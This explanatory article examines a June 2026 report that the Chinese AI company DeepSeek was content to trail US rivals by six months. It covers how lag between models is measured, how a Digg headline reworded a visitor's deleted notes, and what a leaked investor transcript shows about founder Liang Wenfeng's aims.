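# The June 2026 report that DeepSeek was content to stay six months behind US rivals

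## DeepSeek and what "months behind" means

On 10 June 2026 Niko McCarty, who had visited the Hangzhou headquarters of the Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) company DeepSeek, published notes describing the company as content, for now, to remain about six months behind its US rivals. A headline presented this as the company's aim, and the post soon disappeared. The difference matters because a company that merely accepts being behind might catch up if it had more money and chips, while one that wants to be behind would stay there.

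### The company

Liang Wenfeng launched DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, as Griessel (2026) recounts in *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* The company became famous on 20 January 2025, when it released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. DeepSeek claimed that R1 performed as well as competitors such as ChatGPT at a fraction of the cost. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta set up four "war rooms" in response. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the release an "AI Sputnik moment", a phrase Liu (2026) repeated a year and a half later in *China’s DeepSeek to at Least Double Workforce in Race to AGI*.

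R1 was an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download its parameters (the numbers set during training) and run it. The best-known US models are closed, so customers send questions to the developer's servers instead of running the model themselves. DeepSeek's next major generation, V4, was also open-weight. DeepSeek (2026) released a preview in two sizes on 24 April 2026. The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion of them, about 3 per cent, are active (used) for any one token (a word or piece of a word). The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes this "mixture of experts" design, in which a routing step sends each token to only a few specialised blocks of the model. The design saves compute, the computing power that developers use to train, study or run AI, because the amount needed to run a model depends largely on its number of active parameters.

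The V4 announcement ends by naming DeepSeek's "ultimate goal of AGI", or artificial general intelligence. Liu defines AGI as AI that can match or surpass human cognitive abilities, while Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, describes it more narrowly as human-level general reasoning. A workable definition between the two is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

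DeepSeek had taken no outside investment until 2026. Its first round raised about 50 billion yuan (some $7.4 billion). Caixin's *DeepSeek Plans Major Hiring Spree After $7.4 Billion Funding Round* (2026) also reports this total, citing investors close to the company. Liang contributed the most. According to the Chinese commentary account Guiji Guancha Pro (2026), he put in 20 billion yuan, the internet group Tencent 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 5 billion, and NetEase, JD.com and IDG Capital 3 billion each. A state fund for the AI industry also took part. The same account values the company at about 367.5 billion yuan before the round, which implies about 417.5 billion afterwards. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) cites a source who put the later value slightly lower, at about 400 billion.

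Zhang reports that the round closed in late May, while Liu reports that it closed in June. Either way, DeepSeek had just received or was about to receive an enormous sum when McCarty's post appeared.

Liang's own share is less clear. In April 2026 he raised his directly registered stake from 1 per cent to 34 per cent, as Liu reported in *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm’s Registered Capital*. After the funding round, *DeepSeek创始人梁文锋身家约360亿美元 登顶AI模型创作者富豪榜* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's estimates on the Chinese games site 3DM, put his holding at about 78 per cent. Twenty billion yuan buys only about 5 per cent of a company worth 400 billion, so both figures can be right only if Liang owns much of the company through other entities. The 78 per cent figure is second-hand, but The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng is world’s richest creator of AI models*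 (2026) also suggests a large holding. It gives Bloomberg's estimate of his fortune as $36 billion and highlights how much equity he kept.

A second round followed in the autumn. Yicai's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) describes registration records that show the new investors' vehicle holding 17.3 per cent of the company, which was valued at about 615.5 billion yuan. According to press reports, the round raised 105.5 billion yuan. State-owned investors provided about 27 per cent of that, compared with 2 per cent of the first round, according to reporting by The Information that Caijing relayed in *梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). If Liang started with 78 per cent and neither bought nor sold shares, he would still own about 65 per cent, so whether DeepSeek is content to trail depends to an unusual degree on what he wants.

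### How to measure a lag

The frontier is the set of most capable AI models at a given date; unless stated otherwise, it includes only models released to the public. A follower's lag is a length of time. Suppose the follower releases a model at time *t* with capability *c*, and a leader first reached *c* at time *s*. Then

lag = *t* − *s*.

Capability has to be measured by some test, and *s* is the date of the earliest leading model that scored at least *c* on it. That date can depend heavily on the choice of test, as an invented example shows. Alder is the leading company and Birch is the follower.

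| Release date | Model | Coding test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | Alder 1 | 50 | 30 |
| 1 April 2025 | Alder 2 | 60 | 40 |
| 1 July 2025 | Alder 3 | 70 | 55 |
| 1 January 2026 | Birch 1 | 70 | 40 |
| 1 March 2026 | Alder 4 | 80 | 65 |

Birch 1's lag behind Alder on the same day depends on the test. Birch 1 scores 70 on the coding test, a score Alder first reached on 1 July 2025, so the lag is six months. It scores 40 on the puzzle test, a score Alder reached on 1 April 2025, so the lag is nine months.

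Because leaders release models in steps, a small difference in score can also produce a large difference in lag. If Birch 1 had scored 71 on the coding test, it would have beaten everything Alder had released, and the lag would have been minus two months, because Alder did not pass 71 until March. If it had scored 60, the lag would have been nine months.

A company also falls further behind between its releases. On 1 March 2026 Birch is still selling Birch 1, whose coding ability Alder had offered eight months earlier. The lag at release is still six months, but the time since Alder first offered the same ability grows by a month every month until Birch releases its next model. The V4 technical report estimates that V4-Pro trails the frontier by about three to six months in reasoning. If that was right on 24 April, then by 10 June, with no newer DeepSeek model out, the company's best public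 model was roughly four and a half to seven and a half months behind. The "about six months" in the June notes is in the middle of that range.

The gaps measured on real tests vary as widely as those in the invented ones. On a capabilities index that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many tests, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. For computer security skills alone, a finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* pools 17 tests and finds a gap of roughly four to six months on the nine public ones but eight to ten months on the eight private ones. The questions in private, or held-out, tests are kept secret, so a developer is unlikely to have trained on them. That makes the larger figure the safer guide to general ability, though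 the public scores aren't simply inflated. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, calls it naive to attribute the standing of Chinese models to overfitting, or training too closely to the tests. It finds open-weight models very far behind on a few unusual tests and unexpectedly strong on many others.

The lag can disappear on a single test. DeepSeek's smaller model of September 2026 scored 74.2 per cent on Deep-SWE, a software engineering test, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 74.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.0. By the definition above, DeepSeek was ahead of both on that test, though its lead over Opus 5 was 0.2 points.

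The measured lag depends as much on the choice of model as on the choice of test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* applies the same definition of lag to a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It finds the widest gap, 9.8 months, for DeepSeek's V3, released on 26 December 2024, and the narrowest, 2.2 months, for V4-Pro. Yet *How far behind are open models?* finds the smallest gap around the release of DeepSeek's R1, 25 days after V3. Most of these figures compare all open-weight models with all closed ones. Other Chinese developers, such as Moonshot AI and Z AI, make some of the best open models, so the group average does not measure DeepSeek's own lag.

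The lag also depends on which dates are compared. Suppose Alder finished training Alder 3 on 1 March 2025 and spent four months testing it before release, while Birch finished training on 1 December and released a month later. Measured from the end of training, Birch's lag on the coding test is nine months instead of six. Training dates are a better guide to the gap in know-how, while release dates show what customers could get. Even a release date can be ambiguous. DeepSeek lists a V4 preview on 24 April 2026 and a general release of V4-Pro on 13 August. Counting from August adds nearly four months to V4-Pro's lag, unless the August version was also a better model.

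Unreleased models can make the lag even longer. If Alder had a model that scored 70 on the coding test on 1 January 2025 but never released it, Birch's true lag behind Alder was a full year. Outsiders can seldom measure this lag, and the studies above don't include it. But someone in the field who talks of being "six months behind" may be counting the rival's unreleased models.

DeepSeek's technical report gives a gap of three to six months, but Zhang describes minutes of an investor meeting in which DeepSeek puts itself 12 to 18 months behind the leading US companies. Neither DeepSeek nor Liang had confirmed those minutes when Zhang wrote. Even if they are genuine, the two estimates need not conflict, because the report compares scores on reasoning tests and the minutes cite no test.

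### Being behind, being content, and aiming to be behind

The claim that DeepSeek is six months behind is about models and dates, and tests can support or undermine it regardless of how anyone at the company feels. The claim that DeepSeek is content to be six months behind is about an attitude, and the evidence for it is what the company's leaders say and whether they strain to catch up. The claim that DeepSeek aims to be six months behind attributes a plan to the company, which would mean it has chosen the gap and would act to keep it.

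Being content to trail by six months, unlike aiming to, is compatible with going faster when the chance comes. Suppose Birch's next model turned out to be only one month behind Alder's. If Birch were merely content with six months, it would release the model and be pleased. If it had been aiming for six months, it would conclude that it had overspent, and would cut its budget or wait longer before starting the next model.

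Microsoft once stated such an aim openly. In an April 2025 interview carried by NBC San Diego, its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, explained why the company preferred to build models "three or six months behind". He said that waiting for others to go first made the work cheaper and let Microsoft concentrate on particular uses. "That's actually our strategy, is to really play a very tight second," Suleyman said. Microsoft owned plenty of Nvidia's AI chips at the time but was not using them to build the most advanced models. The case is persuasive because Microsoft had resources that it held back, and it stated both how far behind it meant to stay and why.

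The strategy did not last. eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO* (2026) reports that by 2026 Suleyman was saying Microsoft had to be able to train its own models "at the absolute frontier". Even a sincere statement of this kind describes a company's position only at the time it is made, and McCarty qualified his description of DeepSeek's attitude with "for now".

Aiming to be six months behind can also mean trying to catch up, if a company is currently further behind than that. In the minutes that Zhang describes, DeepSeek wants to narrow its gap from 12–18 months to three to six months.

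## What the visitor wrote and how the headline changed it

The idea that DeepSeek was content to trail its US rivals comes from one post of about 500 words, titled "Notes on DeepSeek". McCarty published it on X at 12:30 UTC on Wednesday 10 June 2026 (8:30 pm in Hangzhou), according to the timestamp encoded in the post's address.

McCarty's original post disappeared the same day, and only copies survive. The source for its wording is a reader's repost of the full text in *Notes on DeepSeek*, a thread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The repost is probably accurate. An early snapshot of the thread on frontpage, a site that mirrors Hacker News, shows that three readers quoted the post before anyone mentioned that it was gone, and their quotations match the repost. None of them quoted the sentence about being six months behind, but the headline that appeared the same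 day used the same figure.

### A biology writer in Hangzhou

McCarty writes about biology. He began a doctorate in bioengineering at the California Institute of Technology, left after the pandemic closed the laboratories, and trained in science journalism at New York University. He told the university's student newspaper, Washington Square News (2025), that the programme got him his first job as a staff journalist. According to the Roots of Progress Institute's *Niko McCarty* page, he spent a year in data journalism before moving to Boston. He later joined Asimov, a Boston biotechnology company, and founded Asimov Press, which publishes writing about science. The newsletter archive of McCarty (2026) has seven entries between December 2025 and 18 May 2026, and all but a test message are about biology. The entry most directly about AI describes an OpenAI experiment that used GPT-5 to improve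 a method of joining pieces of DNA.

In his notes on DeepSeek, McCarty named neither of the managers he met, quoted very little of what they told him and cited no documents. A reporter who covered AI might have asked which test and which US model "six months behind" referred to, and whether the comparison included models the US companies had not released. Without those details, nobody can check the figure against a particular measurement.

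He wrote that "we" had visited the headquarters "last Tuesday", without naming his companions. Since he posted on a Wednesday, that could mean 9 June or 2 June. Most people would have written "yesterday" if they meant 9 June, so 2 June is more likely.

### What the notes contain

The visitors came to a twelve-storey building with no DeepSeek sign on the street or in the lobby. McCarty asked why, and the team replied that "there are many companies in this building, and we are not special". The visitors met the head of data and the head of infrastructure. McCarty guessed that the head of infrastructure was about 30 and seemed to be one of the country's best experts on building and powering AI facilities. On a short walk through the labs, he saw mostly young people and a lot of discussion.

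He wrote that DeepSeek had 300 staff, at most a tenth as many as Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, and that its people "don't care to scale further just yet". He listed its main competitors as Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), ByteDance and Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi). He wrote that the companies often poached one another's staff and that DeepSeek had a reputation for being very smart and "cool". Its team followed Western commentators on AI, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, but the people he met said they had never met anyone from Anthropic. They also told him that they did no red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and that job loss worried them more than an AI takeover.

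Other visitors' accounts support parts of this background. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* cites Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who also toured the labs, for the view that Chinese developers still see DeepSeek as the "respected technical leader". It also describes labs that looked towards Silicon Valley and technicians who used Anthropic's coding tool to build their own models. This fits McCarty's description of a team that reads American writers and of young people who reach Claude through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location.

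The last paragraph of the notes made the news. The visitors asked about the company's highlight so far and its plans for an "exit", which in business usually means a sale or a stock-market listing. The team named R1, then almost seventeen months old, as its great achievement, though V4 had come out less than seven weeks earlier. McCarty recorded no answer about an exit. He observed that the team "did not gesticulate at a future model or vision" and seemed proudest of what it had already done. He then wrote that they were "content for now to remain ~6 months behind U.S. companies" while keeping a lower profile and a smaller team.

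### Whose view the six-month sentence expresses

McCarty did not put that sentence in quotation marks or introduce it with "they said". Elsewhere in the notes he often attributed statements to the team, writing that they "said no" about red teaming and "said that their highlight and great achievement was R1". The only full sentence he quoted from anyone at DeepSeek was the one about the building.

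One of the managers may have told the visitor directly that the company was happy to be six months behind, and he may have paraphrased. He may also have combined several remarks about staying small and out of the public eye. Or he may have inferred the attitude because he asked about the future and the answer was about R1. The placement of the sentence suggests at least some inference, since it comes directly after his remark about what the team *seemed* proudest of. The notes also contain generalisations that can only be his own, such as that China as a whole "seems to treat AI as just another technology". One Hacker News reader disputed that claim, pointing to state funding for AI chips, a national push to adopt AI and a meeting between Xi Jinping and technology executives.

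The six-month figure may not have come from the managers either. In April, DeepSeek's own technical report had put V4-Pro three to six months behind the frontier, and the estimate had circulated in English. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, a weekly briefing on AI, listed it among that week's main news. A visitor who had prepared for the meeting could have already known the number, in which case the only new information in the sentence is that DeepSeek was "content" with the gap.

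That word applies to more than the lag. In McCarty's sentence, the team accepts being behind while it keeps a lower profile and a smaller staff, which suggests a trade. A company might dislike being six months behind and still prefer it to hiring thousands of people. One reader in the Hacker News thread remembered a post on X that said DeepSeek opposed the long hours common in Chinese technology companies and had a family-like atmosphere that helped it keep staff whom richer rivals wanted. One person's memory of someone else's post is weak evidence, but it suggests what DeepSeek might have been protecting by staying small.

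Several readers also saw a commercial reason for DeepSeek to be content, arguing that its low prices mattered more than having the best model. One paid $10 a month for a service that ran mostly on DeepSeek's smaller V4 model, and estimated that jobs costing pennies there would have cost more than $30 on an employer's coding assistant. If many customers reason this way, a company can do well while behind its rivals. These are reasons DeepSeek could be content, but none of the readers claimed to know that it was.

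### From a post to a headline

The headline appeared on Digg, a news aggregator. Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news* reported that Digg had relaunched in May 2026 as a site about AI, following about 1,000 researchers, investors and commentators. Gizmodo's *Remember Digg?*, citing TechCrunch, reports that the site chooses stories by analysing how popular a subject is on X and how people feel about it. A post can therefore rise on Digg because many people in the field are discussing it, even if no one has confirmed it.

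Three changes of wording turned McCarty's impression into something closer to a corporate plan.

| | McCarty's post | Digg's headline |
|---|---|---|
| The lag | "content for now to remain ~6 months behind" | "aims to remain" behind |
| Staff | "don't care to scale further just yet" | no plans to grow |
| The source | one visitor's post about a visit | "meeting notes" |

The first change matters most because Digg turned McCarty's description of how people felt about their position into a goal. Nothing in the notes suggests that DeepSeek would hold back to stay behind its US rivals. Digg also left out "for now", which limited McCarty's statement to the summer of 2026.

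The wording about staff changed in a similar way. Someone who does not care to expand "just yet", as McCarty put it, probably expects to expand eventually and may already have a plan for it. Digg's "no plans to grow" rules that out. Liu later reported that DeepSeek meant to at least double its workforce, which contradicts Digg's version, while McCarty's might only have gone out of date.

Digg's description of the source as "meeting notes" is defensible if read literally, because McCarty attended a meeting and wrote notes. But most readers would take the phrase to mean a record made by or for the participants, perhaps an internal document, which would make the claim sound far more authoritative than a visitor's recollections. The phrase became more confusing in July, when an unauthenticated transcript of Liang's meeting with investors leaked. Readers who remembered the June headline could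 easily have assumed that both stories came from the same sort of record.

Digg told readers in its headline what DeepSeek was aiming for, then correctly acknowledged in the text below that no source confirmed an internal target.

The emphasis also came from Digg. Commenters in the Hacker News thread, who were reacting to the post itself, most often quoted the passage about China treating AI as an ordinary technology, which some found "refreshing". They said almost nothing about the six-month sentence.

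### The doubts

Readers objected at once that DeepSeek's hiring pattern pointed towards growth, that the company rarely talks to outsiders, and that much of its talent works in Beijing.

The point about hiring is the strongest, because a company spends time and money on job advertisements but not on a remark to a visitor. It counts mainly against the idea that DeepSeek did not want to grow. The company could still have been content with its lag, since it might hire simply to keep pace.

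The company's reputation for secrecy is a weaker reason to doubt the notes. White's *Eight Days in China* describes evenings in April 2026 at the same table as researchers from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other developers. According to afraw's *Mandate of AI*, a group of writers, researchers and podcasters toured four Chinese cities in late April, including Hangzhou, and visited "almost every major Chinese lab". Foreign visitors were common that spring and at least some of them met DeepSeek's staff, so a visit to the headquarters in June is plausible.

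The objection about Beijing concerns how much of the company McCarty saw, not the accuracy of his notes. He wrote that the big labs cluster in Beijing, with Hangzhou, DeepSeek's home, as the main exception. If many of DeepSeek's researchers worked in Beijing, he would have missed many of the people who develop its models. White found conversations in Hangzhou quieter and more focused on infrastructure than those elsewhere. McCarty's group met the head of infrastructure and may have heard only one side of the company.

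Some Hacker News readers objected to the tone of the notes. One, who lived in China, compared them to a description of a lunch meeting and called them "void of actual information". Another called them a puff piece by "someone who didn't know (or didn't care) they were being managed". The second charge is plausible, since companies do prepare for visitors. But a company that wanted to impress a foreign writer would be unlikely to tell him that it did no red teaming and was content to be behind. If DeepSeek was managing McCarty, it probably wanted to seem modest.

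Another reader attributed the lag to DeepSeek's reliance on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, rather than to anyone's attitude. A developer that depends on distillation can't reach the frontier first, because someone else has to build the stronger model. The suspicion had a basis, since Gwern's *‘DeepSeek’ directory*, an index of writing about the company, lists a 2026 report in which Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its models. Gwern's summary puts the combined total for the three companies at more than 16 million conversations and 24,000 fake accounts. Other readers replied that DeepSeek had published too much original work to be a mere copyist, and one denied that its model was a distillation at all. The two views are partly compatible, since a company can invent efficient methods and still learn from a rival's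 outputs. But to the extent that distillation did hold DeepSeek back, its lag resulted from how it worked, and being content would have meant accepting that.

### The deletion

Judging by the times in the early snapshot, a reader reported the post gone between about 20 and 80 minutes after someone linked to it on Hacker News. That reader had saved a copy on Pastebin, a site for sharing plain text, and another reader then pasted the text into the thread. Gwern's directory lists a "Notes on DeepSeek" from 2026, apparently the same text, but gives the author as "Anonymous", so anyone who finds it there can't tell that a biology writer wrote it.

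McCarty is not known to have explained why he deleted the post or to have written about the visit again. One reader wrote "Sorry you had to remove this post", as if somebody had made him do it, but offered no evidence and added that the notes seemed to contain only public information. DeepSeek or his companions may have asked him to take the post down. He may also have regretted publishing a private conversation, or disliked the attention. It isn't clear whether Digg's headline appeared before or after he deleted the post, so it may not have influenced his decision.

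The deletion also doesn't help settle whether the notes were right, because a company that values a low profile might object to an accurate report as much as an inaccurate one.

### What two managers can reveal about strategy

McCarty is most reliable on what he saw, such as the unmarked building and the young staff. His figure of 300 employees is less direct, but it can be checked against other records. It is harder to judge the team's mood from a single visit, and even harder to judge the company's strategy.

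The managers' attitude is hard to judge partly because modest people make modest remarks whatever their plans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks DeepSeek is equally likely to be content or racing to catch up. If it is content, there is an 80 per cent chance that its managers will sound relaxed about the gap to a visitor. If it is racing, the chance is still 50 per cent, because its staff tell guests that they are "not special". Hearing the relaxed remark then raises the probability that DeepSeek is content from 50 per cent to 80/(80 + 50), or about 62 per cent. If McCarty inferred the attitude from what the managers left out, the increase should be smaller, because managers at a racing company may well keep quiet about their next model.

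McCarty also recorded nothing about chips or computing power, which might be the constraint that matters most. The head of infrastructure should have known better than almost anyone in the company whether DeepSeek could get enough chips. Being content to stay six months behind could mean that DeepSeek chose that position or that it had accepted one it could not change. Suleyman's statement about Microsoft was much better evidence of a strategy, because he was the executive in charge and spoke in his own name.

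At DeepSeek the person in that position was Liang, and McCarty did not list him among the people he met. Two older items in Gwern's directory suggest that the founder was less relaxed than his managers appeared. An interview with him is titled "We're Done Following. It's Time to Lead", and a Reuters headline from June 2025 describes him as balking at the progress of a planned model called R2. Both are headlines and deserve the same caution as Digg's. The leaked transcript of Liang's meeting with DeepSeek's investors on 20 May, two or three weeks before McCarty's visit, gives far more detail about where he wanted the company to be.

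## What DeepSeek's founder told investors

Liang spoke to the investors online for nearly four hours. In the leaked May transcript, his estimates of how far DeepSeek was behind the United States range from six months to two years, and he treats six months as a goal.

### The leaked record

The transcript spread as a 42-page PDF. Yao (2026), in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*, reports that the file dates the recording to 20 May 2026, gives its length as 3 hours 44 minutes, and dates the written version to 16 July. According to a note in the file, speech-recognition software produced the text and an AI system tidied it, without separating the speakers. Yao looked for the original audio but found no public copy.

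Late on 22 July the Chinese media account called elsewhere published 52 quotations from Liang in *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* and said that his sayings had been circulating for a month. The full file spread the same evening, according to iFeng Tech's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), and on 23 July much of the Chinese business press carried some version of it. Tencent Technology sorted the remarks by subject into 118 numbered points, which appeared in Wallstreetcn's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*. A fuller Chinese text, hosted by the investment site Gelonghui, keeps the order of the meeting and includes the investors' questions. The minutes that Zhang described in English contain the same main figures. Momentum Works (2026), which covers Asian technology businesses, translated some of the questions and answers but left out the passage on the gap with the US.

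The Gelonghui text labels the speakers, although the PDF did not, so somebody must have added the labels afterwards. Some technical terms are clearly wrong. One investor asks about bringing DeepSeek's coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming tasks on their own) up to the level of "Office" and "MIS". Momentum Works takes "MIS" to mean Miles, which it describes as DeepSeek's own training framework, but it makes little sense for a company to try to catch up with its own framework. More probably, the software mistranscribed Opus and Mythos, two of Anthropic's models. If so, Liang called reaching Opus a fairly certain target and reaching Mythos only a goal.

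Between Liang's presentation and the questions, the host warned the investors that Liang had shared a good deal of sensitive information. He asked them not to pass on figures, including the number of chips, or share screen recordings. Liang may therefore have spoken more freely than he would have in an interview. He was also taking the investors' money, which gave him a reason to sound ambitious.

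### Whether the transcript is genuine

Neither Liang nor DeepSeek is known to have confirmed or denied the record since it leaked. The best outside support comes from Li and Wen (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, an article in China's National Business Daily. They obtained the record and checked it with a single unnamed source, an institution that had invested in DeepSeek and so was in a position to know. The institution said that the meeting took place in May and that the content was authentic.

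Yao points to a Bloomberg report of 22 May, two days after the date on the recording, in which unnamed sources said DeepSeek's managers had told potential investors that research would come before short-term profit. Bloomberg also reported that Liang repeated his commitment to AGI and open models at an investor meeting. In June, a month before the leak, Jiang wrote that Liang had repeatedly stressed the AGI goal to investors in May. These reports support the recording's setting and general message, but none contains the figures for the lag.

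Yao also observes that the text sounds like Liang, who described an enormous goal and played down his own importance in his published interviews of 2023 and 2024. That is weaker evidence, because a language model or anyone who had read those interviews could imitate his manner. A mistaken forecast in the transcript is harder to attribute to a forger. Liang expects the next version of DeepSeek's model around the end of June, but the full version of V4 slipped past mid-July, and public testing of the smaller model began only on 31 July. Someone inventing the speech in July would have had little reason to include a date that had already passed.

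The transcript is therefore probably genuine in substance, although the software may have misheard any single word or number in it.

### The suspended funding round

The leak disrupted DeepSeek's second funding round. The company had opened talks within weeks of closing the first, according to Jiang (2026), in *China’s DeepSeek eyes US$70b valuation in new talks weeks after first round*. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, report that it wanted at least 10 billion yuan, at a valuation of at least 480 billion yuan before the new money. Some prospective investors had expected to sign within days, but in late July DeepSeek told them verbally that they would not. People familiar with the matter attributed the suspension partly to Liang's frustration over online reports of what he had told investors during the first round. Fan and Li wrote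 for Bloomberg, which had not verified the transcript.

Liang's reaction is some further evidence that the remarks were real. A forgery might have angered him as much, but he could have denied it.

By early August DeepSeek had restarted the paused round and was seeking 50 billion yuan at a valuation of 500 billion, according to a Caijing story carried by Wallstreetcn as *报道：DeepSeek重启融资，投前估值5000亿元*. The company and the investors in the talks wanted to keep the rest of the process quiet. The target later rose to 80 billion and then 100 billion, and the round closed in October at about that size, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026). That was about ten times the minimum DeepSeek had sought in July.

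Newspaper reports that DeepSeek was one or two years behind evidently did not put investors off. Huxiu reports that most of the outside institutions hold their shares indirectly and cannot sell for five years. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* says that Liang was reportedly furious about the leak and that he pushed back plans for a stock-market listing. Any such delay seems to have been small. In July Bloomberg expected a filing as soon as the end of 2026, and in October Huxiu still gave that as the earliest date.

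### Five estimates of the lag

Early in the questions, an investor asked whether a shortage of computing hardware would hold China back on the way to AGI, and whether cleverer models might make up for it. Liang acknowledged that DeepSeek lacked compute and said the company offset this in three ways. He numbered only the first, which was to put up with models that are smaller than the American ones and lag behind them. He added that one benefit of lagging is that it gives a company more time to use ingenious methods. The transcript then breaks off for an investor's "thank you".

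This remark is the closest to the June notes, but its tone is different. The Chinese verb Liang uses, *chengshou*, means to bear or withstand. People use it for losses and pressure, so it does not imply that he was content with the lag. Liang also says DeepSeek had too little computing power to do otherwise, a reason McCarty does not mention.

He did not explain how a lag helps a company find better methods, but presumably the leader has to pay for experiments that fail. A follower can see which approach worked, skip most of the failures and spend its smaller budget on reaching the same result more cheaply. Like distillation, this works only while another company is ahead.

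Liang then gave several estimates of how far DeepSeek was behind the United States. He said it was perhaps 12 months, or perhaps 12 to 18, or 6 to 12. He then said that, put simply, DeepSeek was two years behind and had done the work with a twentieth of the American computing power. In the next sentence he changed the gap to "one to two years" and repeated the computing figure.

These five estimates, given within a few lines, range from 6 to 24 months. Like McCarty, Liang named no test or rival model and did not say whether he was counting unreleased ones. He called the one-to-two-year version a "narrative", so he was probably giving investors a simple way to think about the company instead of a measurement. Zhang and iFeng Tech both chose 12 to 18 months for their summaries, which is a reasonable middle range but makes Liang sound more definite than he was. A year fits most of what he said,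 since it falls within every estimate except the flat "two years".

### Six months as a target

Liang wanted DeepSeek to cut its lag behind US companies to six months or three, using "a fraction" of their compute, by which he meant more than a twentieth. "I think this is a goal," he said, without setting a date. He thought DeepSeek might overtake US companies in a few chosen areas, but considered it unrealistic to overtake them across the board while they had something like ten times the computing power.

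McCarty said DeepSeek was content to stay six months behind its US rivals, whereas Liang hoped to narrow a longer lag to six months.

Reaching a six-month lag would be hard because the leader keeps advancing. Suppose DeepSeek is 15 months behind and wants to be 6 months behind in 18 months. It would have to match the 18 months of progress the leader makes in that time and make up another 9. That is 27 months of progress in 18, or one and a half times the leader's pace. Even if DeepSeek were content to stay six months behind, it would have to advance as fast as the leader, which in this industry means spending more every year.

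The compute target also rises as US companies add computing power. If a US company has 100 units and DeepSeek has 5, DeepSeek needs four times its current supply to reach a fifth of that company's level. If the US company doubles its supply in the meantime, DeepSeek needs eight times as much as it has now.

Asked how long AGI would take, Liang predicted that Chinese models would be roughly level with foreign ones within a year or two, and might be able to replace them before the end of 2026. This seems to conflict with the earlier points that DeepSeek was perhaps two years behind and could not expect to overtake its rivals across the board.

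Liang's word for "replace" was *pingti*, a shopper's term for an affordable substitute that does the same job. A model can be a good enough substitute for most customers while the best American model is still ahead on the hardest tasks. Liang was also speaking of Chinese developers in general and of what he called the current paradigm, the present way of building models. He may also have meant that Chinese models would take a year to match the foreign models of May 2026, which would put them a year behind.

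Liang attached little importance to catching up with US rivals. A model that did so still "isn't AGI", he said, because AGI would have to keep learning after its training, as a new employee does in the first two months of a job. He thought nobody had found a method that worked well, and that looking for one took ideas more than chips. This may be why a lag on current models might bother him less than it would a rival. If the decisive step is still to come and does not depend mainly on compute, a company that is a year behind on today's models may have a fair chance of taking it.

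There is a serious objection to that view, based on what Liang himself told the investors. He said that AI can speed up AI research, so progress may become non-linear. In that case the company with the best model also has the best research assistant, and a lag of a year could grow. Liang said the change would be gradual, with no critical point. The two remarks are compatible, but only the second would reassure a company that is behind. DeepSeek was acting on the first, since Liang said the main purpose of its next model was to be useful to its own developers.

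### Restraint

In his presentation, Liang returned most often to the word *kezhi* (restraint), which he called a strategy. He meant that DeepSeek should deliberately leave money and customers to others, because a company that tries to take everything will meet too much resistance to succeed.

Prices were his main example. DeepSeek charges enough for access to its models to recover the cost of the hardware in ten months. A machine that lasts five years, the life Liang assumed for Nvidia's chips, would bring in six times its price, which is presumably where his figure of a "sixfold" profit comes from. The true profit is smaller, because a sixth of that income pays for the machine and there are running costs. He believed DeepSeek could have nearly doubled its revenue by doubling its prices, because customers would use almost as much, but it had chosen not to. He said employees cheered in the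 company's group chat when it once cut a model's price by three quarters.

Liang took the same view of users. When people flooded in after R1's release, DeepSeek could have spent heavily to keep them and compete with ByteDance, but it spent little on serving them. He said that at one point the company did not even want to maintain the service, but the users would not leave. He called consumer apps and this year's sales to businesses sesame seeds compared with the watermelons further along the road. DeepSeek would also stay out of video generation, which he thought was a good business but had little bearing on intelligence.

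All this resembles the company McCarty visited, which had no sign on its building and little interest in growing "just yet". A team that had heard about restraint for years might well seem content to a visitor. But Liang's restraint applied to profit, market share and side projects, and he justified it as a way to raise the odds of reaching AGI. It did not extend to computing power. He told the investors that DeepSeek would buy as many chips as it could at a reasonable price, and that he would be delighted to spend all their money within six months. He worried that there would not be enough chips for sale.

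### Did the founder and his staff disagree?

The managers in Hangzhou may have been happy to stay six months behind while Liang wanted to close the gap. The transcript gives some reason to take the staff's attitude seriously. Liang claimed that he decided by consensus and had little power to push through anything his colleagues did not already want. He added that each employee might understand the company's vision differently. If most of them had been satisfied with their position, his target would have mattered less. But he controlled most of the shares, and investors were funding the company to pursue his target.

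The other reading is that both accounts describe a company that tolerates a lag for the moment and is trying to shorten it. McCarty's "for now" and "just yet" fit this reading, and Liang gave a reason for the tolerance. He told the investors that his only essential interest was to keep the team together. As long as nobody left, he said, DeepSeek would certainly reach AGI, and other setbacks could delay it by at most about a year. A manager who believed this could be relaxed about a six-month lag and still work to shorten it. ChinaTalk similarly writes that Liang "doesn't sound like he is racing against time" in the transcript, and adds that a follower has an interest in hoping the race is far from over.

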